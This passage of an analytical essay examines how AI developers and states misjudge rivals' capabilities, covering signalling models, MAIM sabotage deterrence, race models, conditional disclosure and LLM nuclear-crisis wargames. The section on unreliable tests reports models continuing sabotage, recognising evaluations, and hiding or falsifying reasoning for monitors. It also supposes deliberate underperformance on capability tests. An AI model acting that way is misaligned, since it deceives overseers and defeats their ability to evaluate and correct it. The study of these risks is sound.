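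These changes affect what a rival can infer from silence. When companies released their best models quickly, a company that had released nothing new probably had nothing much better. A rival might start with even odds that a company has a far stronger model. If a company with such a model would keep quiet only one time in ten, silence should lower the rival's estimate to 9 per cent. If it would keep quiet eight times in ten, silence should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. Holding models back for safety therefore has the side effect of making silence nearly uninformative, as wartime censorship did with the American journals.

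The German case suggests that a developer with a strong secret model can easily assume its competitors have one too, as the Germans wrongly did with tabun. That assumption would have been correct for Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. A developer without such a model may wrongly dismiss rumours of one, as American gas experts did in 1942. This is an inference from a single historical case, and AI companies can learn about each other from staff who move between competitors and talk to journalists, a source the gas experts lacked.

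### Safety warnings as signs of progress

A developer that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals that it may be ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders to fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of what competitors learn from such warnings, but notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI gave a clearer example of a company reacting to a rival's progress when it reported that it had launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

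In the model, a laboratory privately knows how advanced it is and whether its tests have found proof of a dangerous capability. Such findings are more common in advanced projects. A laboratory with proof can stay silent or publish a warning, which lets others prepare defences. A competitor sees only whether there is a warning, then decides whether to speed up its own research. Speeding up is more attractive if the laboratory is advanced, provided the competitor can still catch up. An advanced laboratory withholds warnings more often because it has a lead to protect and so loses more when the competitor speeds up.

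This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the competitor speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the laboratory issuing a warning is advanced. A laboratory gains 4 from issuing a warning but loses an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses a further 4 and a less advanced one a further 2. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories issue warnings about 10 per cent of their findings and the others about 15 per cent, so half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. The competitor is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after half of the warnings.

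If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning from 4 to 6, the two publication rates rise to 15 and 22.5 per cent. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, but the competitor now speeds up after three-quarters of them. Ding points out that anyone studying only the published warnings would miss this change. He also finds that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though they provoke competitors, but that subsidies can remove this guarantee.

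A competitor learns much less from silence than from a warning. Suppose also that 30 per cent of tests find something dangerous, and that 30 per cent of the laboratories with no such finding are advanced. Before hearing anything, the competitor should put the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 39 per cent. A warning raises this to 50 per cent, while silence lowers it by less than half a percentage point. The 1981 disclosure result that silence exposes the weak does not hold here, because speaking has drawbacks and many silent laboratories have nothing to report.

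Unlike the German experts, the competitor in Ding's model knows the true odds. If it instead thought that 90 per cent of such laboratories were advanced, it would speed up its research after every warning in this example, and the laboratories would publish fewer warnings once they noticed. This reasoning goes beyond Ding's model, but if it is right, overestimating rivals could both speed up research and make safety information scarcer.

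### Deterrence by sabotage

Overestimating a rival is more dangerous when governments are prepared to attack AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on such attacks. They worry that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state control over all the others. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to make the bid.

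Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on attacking first, whereas mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff its name recalls, relies on each side being able to destroy the other after being attacked. A state would sabotage a project when it perceived an imminent threat, so its belief about the project would matter more than the project itself.

In the inequality from the previous section, B + pR > C + pN, R is the gain from destroying the feared capability. It was about zero for Germany, but it is the main reason a state would consider sabotage. Suppose an attack on a rival's superintelligence project has no other benefit (B is zero), the loss from retaliation (C) is 8, the gain from destroying the project (R) is 80, and the project cannot yet do any harm (N is zero). The state attacks once it puts the chance that the rival has such a project, p, above 0.1, whereas in the earlier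 example a 10 per cent suspicion was enough to make a German planner hold back.

If the rival already had a superintelligence that could survive the attack and strike back, N would be large and R small, and a stronger belief that the rival had one would encourage caution. A false belief that a rival is about to build a superintelligence could therefore start a conflict, while a false belief that it already has one could prevent conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues do not draw these conclusions, which are inferred from the German comparison.

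The main objection to MAIM is that states cannot observe each other's projects well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this case at length. Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them. Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could happen faster than spies could report it, and that the United States alone has a dozen or more laboratories, too many to watch easily.

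In his examples, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash towards superintelligence and sabotage it, or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike on mere suspicion. Better spying might not solve the problem, because the methods a state uses to monitor a project could also help it steal the technology.

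Others share this doubt. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states will respond to a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, but argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. If sabotage could not, R would be smaller.

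Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other verification measures over time, and think a deterrence regime would give states a reason to. They propose drawing the red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond.

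The visibility problem is not unique to MAIM, but a government that has prepared sabotage and said it will use it can act on a mistake more quickly than one that has not. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a rival has crossed the red line, because a data centre where AI systems design their successors may look much like one where they answer customers' questions.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that "ambiguity can be an asset". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is a good argument for being vague about one's response, as Churchill and Roosevelt also were about which gases they would use. But it doesn't cover uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed the line. The German planner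 could stay safe by doing nothing, whereas a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may think that doing nothing is the greatest risk.

Sabotage also gives weaker states a reason to hide their progress. Arnold expects a state to spread false information that it is behind, to avoid an attack. Its rivals would know this, so a state that really was behind would reassure them no more than one that was pretending. Iraq had the same difficulty before 2003.

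Even if a state knew a rival's capability exactly, it could still be unsure of the rival's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on signalling between states, models this separate problem with a game adapted from Fearon's work. One state is on course for a decisive advantage and tries to show that it would not use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The second state sees the signal and must choose between attacking preventively and waiting until the advantage is real. It may attack a restrained rival because it cannot tell that rival from an aggressive one.

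### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Even without sabotage, what rivals know about each other affects how carefully they develop a dangerous technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalised their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the states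 if its rival succeeds, so with an enmity of 0.9 a rival's success is worth 0.1.

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the state with the higher performance always wins. If both capabilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of one-third and a two-in-three chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 or more removes the risk. If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which take risks because they expect to be behind.

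The table gives the average chance of disaster in this extreme case, calculated from the formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9 and every capability within the range equally likely.

| Range of possible capabilities | Neither state knows even its own | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a state that doesn't know whether it is weak has less reason to take risks. Publishing both capabilities reduces the danger slightly when the range is narrow and increases it when the range is wide. With a wide range, two rivals are seldom both weak, but they can still be close, and a race is most dangerous when both rivals know it is close.

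Emery-Xu and colleagues then let luck affect who wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners, and the better public information compares with private information. In one case they plot, public information becomes safer once performance's influence on the outcome falls below a certain level. They conclude that openness about capabilities generally lowers the risk, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. They also find that states spend less on safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This version probably describes AI better than the basic model, since every developer runs its own experiments.

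It is unclear whether the first AI company to automate its research could quickly leave the others behind, as Hendrycks and Khoja think possible. If it could, a small lead would matter enormously and openness could be harmful, but openness would look better if competitors kept catching up within months.

In all these versions the states know the true odds, so none of them includes a mistake like Germany's. A mistake in either direction makes the extreme case worse. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.9 but believes its lead is only 0.3. It cuts its safety level from 1 to one-third, and the error alone creates a two-in-three chance of disaster. If its lead is really 0.3 but it believes it is 0.9, it chooses full safety and falls behind a rival that knows the true gap and has taken almost no safety precautions. The rival wins, and the chance of disaster is about 97 per cent. Real races are less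 extreme, but the example shows that underestimating a competitor can be as dangerous as overestimating one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss how the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, it had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviets had been able to prove their claims. This seems doubtful, because proof of hundreds of Soviet missiles would surely have alarmed Washington even more.

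Albert Einstein gave another example after the war when he said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. In both cases an overestimate made a country build weapons faster, whereas Germany's overestimate, if it had any effect on Hitler, made him less willing to use gas. The German belief may have had both effects.

A developer that overestimates its competitors might likewise take more care not to provoke them, but also train models faster and test them less. This is again an inference from the historical cases. If it is right, an overestimate would do more harm in AI than it did with tabun, because much of the danger of AI comes from development itself. Making tabun killed and injured workers at Dyhernfurth but did not endanger the whole world.

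Firms may also fail to stop because they cannot see whether their rivals have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this problem. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm in the model prefers to stop, but only if its rivals do too. If firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will give up first. This can happen even if no firm overestimates anyone's technology.

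### AI systems that disclose on conditions

AI systems may someday negotiate for companies or governments, and they could have ways of sharing information that people lack. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask how well such systems could cooperate. They start from Fearon's point that private information can lead to war, and expect the same problem in machine learning. They cite an experiment in which an AI agent trained to negotiate by trial and error reached agreement with people less often than one trained to imitate human negotiators.

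Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. Suppose a strong Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A weak Country 2 would accept a fifth of the territory, while a strong one would insist on three-fifths. If Country 1 thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that Country 2 is strong, it does best to offer a fifth and risk a war. A strong Country 2 refuses and fights rather than admit inspectors, because they would expose its weak point and at best get it an offer worth no more than fighting.

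DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Country 2 hands the decision to a device, such as a computer program, that reveals Country 2's strength only if Country 1 has committed, through its own device, to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong Country 2 could then get 0.7 of the territory and Country 1 the remaining 0.3, and each would be 0.1 better off than after a war. More generally, such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it, including outcomes with no losses from conflict.

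Each program has to predict whether the other will cooperate, but if both do this by simulating each other, the simulations never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give the programs a small chance, at each level of simulation, of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same level, so the chain stops. A cheat can occasionally exploit this unconditional cooperation. With a 1 per cent chance at each level, their formula limits the gain from cheating to about 2 per cent of the largest possible payoff.

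DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution can do this. A system would have to prove that the code it shows is the code that governs its behaviour. The code might contain the secret, so they suggest putting copies of the systems in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other and report only the agreed results. Systems from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers had cooperated in advance.

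The German case suggests two further limits to such a scheme. First, a party that benefits from a rival's overestimate has little reason to join unless the agreement benefits it at least as much. The Allies would have gained nothing by proving that they had no nerve agents. Second, a system can disclose only information it has, and the Allies did not know that Germany believed they had nerve agents.

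### When tests are unreliable

An AI developer can be wrong about its own system. Developers and governments measure models by testing them, but models increasingly recognise the tests, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. The institute advised caution in reading these results, partly because the models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

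After an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported a similar failure, admitting that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of such severe misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended). Madison Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

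These examples concern how models behave more than how capable they are. But a model that recognised a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, leading its developer to underestimate its abilities. The developer could not deter anybody with an ability it did not know about, just as Germany's secret tabun did nothing to deter the Allies. If the developer honestly reported the test results to a rival, the rival would underestimate the model too.

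### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models offer some evidence of how AI systems might judge an opponent. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

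On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told about the accident, so its opponent had to decide whether the escalation was intended.

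The models often reasoned explicitly about deception. One wrote that an opponent's "pattern of mismatched signals suggests either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and assumed deception. Neither explanation allows for an accident, although accidents were part of the game and could produce such a mismatch. Governments make this mistake too. Jervis found that people tend to see others' actions as more planned than they are.

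Past behaviour was also a poor guide to what a model would do next. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 per cent of those with one, where it became far more aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. An opponent that had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated it. The samples are small, with each model playing only twelve games against the others, and all three models are older than those now in use.

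Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not adequately account for differences between opponents. A system with that weakness could easily treat every rival as much like the last, which is close to the error the German experts made.

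In Payne's games, threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, which is the most worrying result for deterrence. Conflicts sped up when both sides treated each other's threats as credible. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The games do not reproduce the German situation, because they tested beliefs about an opponent's intentions and next move, not about whether it had a secret weapon. But a false belief in a rival's weapon can restrain a decision-maker only if feeling threatened makes it more cautious, and the models often became more aggressive.
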